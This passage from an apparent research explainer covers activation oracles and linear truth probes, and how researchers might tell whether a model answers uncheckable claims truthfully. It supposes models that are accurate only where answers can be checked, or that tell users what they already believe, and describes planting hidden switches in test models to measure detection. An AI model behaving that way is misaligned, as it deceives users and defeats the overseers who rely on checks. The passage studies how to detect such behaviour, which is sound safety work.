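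The oracles could do more than their training examples required. One test used 20 models that gave users hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internal states. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such tests. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly, don't express uncertainty and don't show how the original model reached its answer.

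An oracle can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone. If someone asks whether a statement is true, such an oracle will give its own assessment, not that of the model under study. The two will usually agree because the oracle began as a copy of that model, so correct answers don't show that the oracle is reading the model's beliefs. An oracle's failure to mention something also doesn't show that it is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too vague to check.

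### What the labels leave open

Suppose someone trains a probe on correctly labelled checkable claims and it makes no mistakes on them. It might be tracking any of at least three properties that differ only on uncheckable claims.

| What the probe tracks | Checkable claims | Uncheckable truths that people doubt | Uncheckable falsehoods that people believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Right | Scored as true | Scored as false |
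| Truth where checkable | Right | Scored arbitrarily | Scored arbitrarily |
| What a person would believe | Right | Scored as false | Scored as true |

With 4,096 activations and 1,116 training statements, infinitely many directions can usually separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly, so the probe's inductive bias determines which one training finds. These directions may classify other statements differently.

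Linear probes have an advantage if a model represents truth along one direction and checkability along another. A linear probe adds the contributions from the two directions, so checkability shifts the scores of all uncheckable claims by the same amount. If the probe ranks truths above falsehoods among checkable claims, it must also do so among uncheckable ones. To track "truth where checkable", it would need a direction that separates truth from falsehood only in checkable claims.

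Such directions may well exist. Ying and colleagues removed the general truth directions from the activations and found others that separated true from false statements in one domain but were close to useless elsewhere. If checkable claims have a direction like this, a probe trained on them could learn it.

A probe could also learn what a person would believe, because representing people's beliefs helps a model predict human writing. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes to read the beliefs of particular characters from a model's activations. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that a supposed truth probe might track how commonly people hold a belief.

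Known misconceptions provide a partial test, because truth and popular belief differ on them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods they would have rejected. The direction that separated the two groups was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not simply tracking what people of that era believed. But researchers can run this test only on errors that somebody has since corrected, so they cannot use it to distinguish truth from what the best-informed people alive today believe.

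### Evidence about the mechanism

Stronger evidence would come from identifying the calculation that produces a model's correct answers and showing that the same calculation produces its uncheckable answers. Researchers can test this by changing part of the calculation and seeing whether both kinds of answer change as expected. They don't need to know which uncheckable answers are right, since they are testing only what the answers depend on.

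A probe can be accurate even if the model's answers don't depend on what it detects. When Ying and colleagues altered a model's activations along domain-specific directions, most of these changes slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. Changes along the general truth direction slightly reduced that preference, even though this direction predicted truth well, so the model may not use it to produce answers.

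If researchers found that a model runs the same calculation on checkable and uncheckable questions, that would be evidence against it having a special rule for uncheckable ones. It would not be evidence against the model using a memorised table of facts or being a human simulator, since neither needs such a rule. Researchers would also need to know what the calculation does and whether it has the necessary information.

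Researchers could also search for a switch, a component that detects whether a question is checkable and changes how the model answers. Failing to find one is informative only if the search would probably have found a switch that existed. Experimenters can measure this with quirky models by planting switches and counting how many a search finds. Suppose it finds 80% of them and never raises a false alarm. After the 200 checks in the earlier example, the hypothesis that the source is accurate only on checkable claims had a probability of 0.25. If every such source had a switch as easy to find as the planted ones, an unsuccessful search would lower that probability to about 0.06 and raise the expected accuracy on uncheckable claims from 0.84 to 0.92. If half of such sources had no switch and just lacked the facts, the expected accuracy would rise only to about 0.88.

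Detecting a human simulator requires a different intervention. Researchers could alter the model's representation of what a person believes, leave its representation of the facts unchanged, and see whether its answer changes. This could expose a model that tells users what they already think. It would work less well on a model that imitates the best-informed people, which might use a single representation for both the facts and those people's beliefs.
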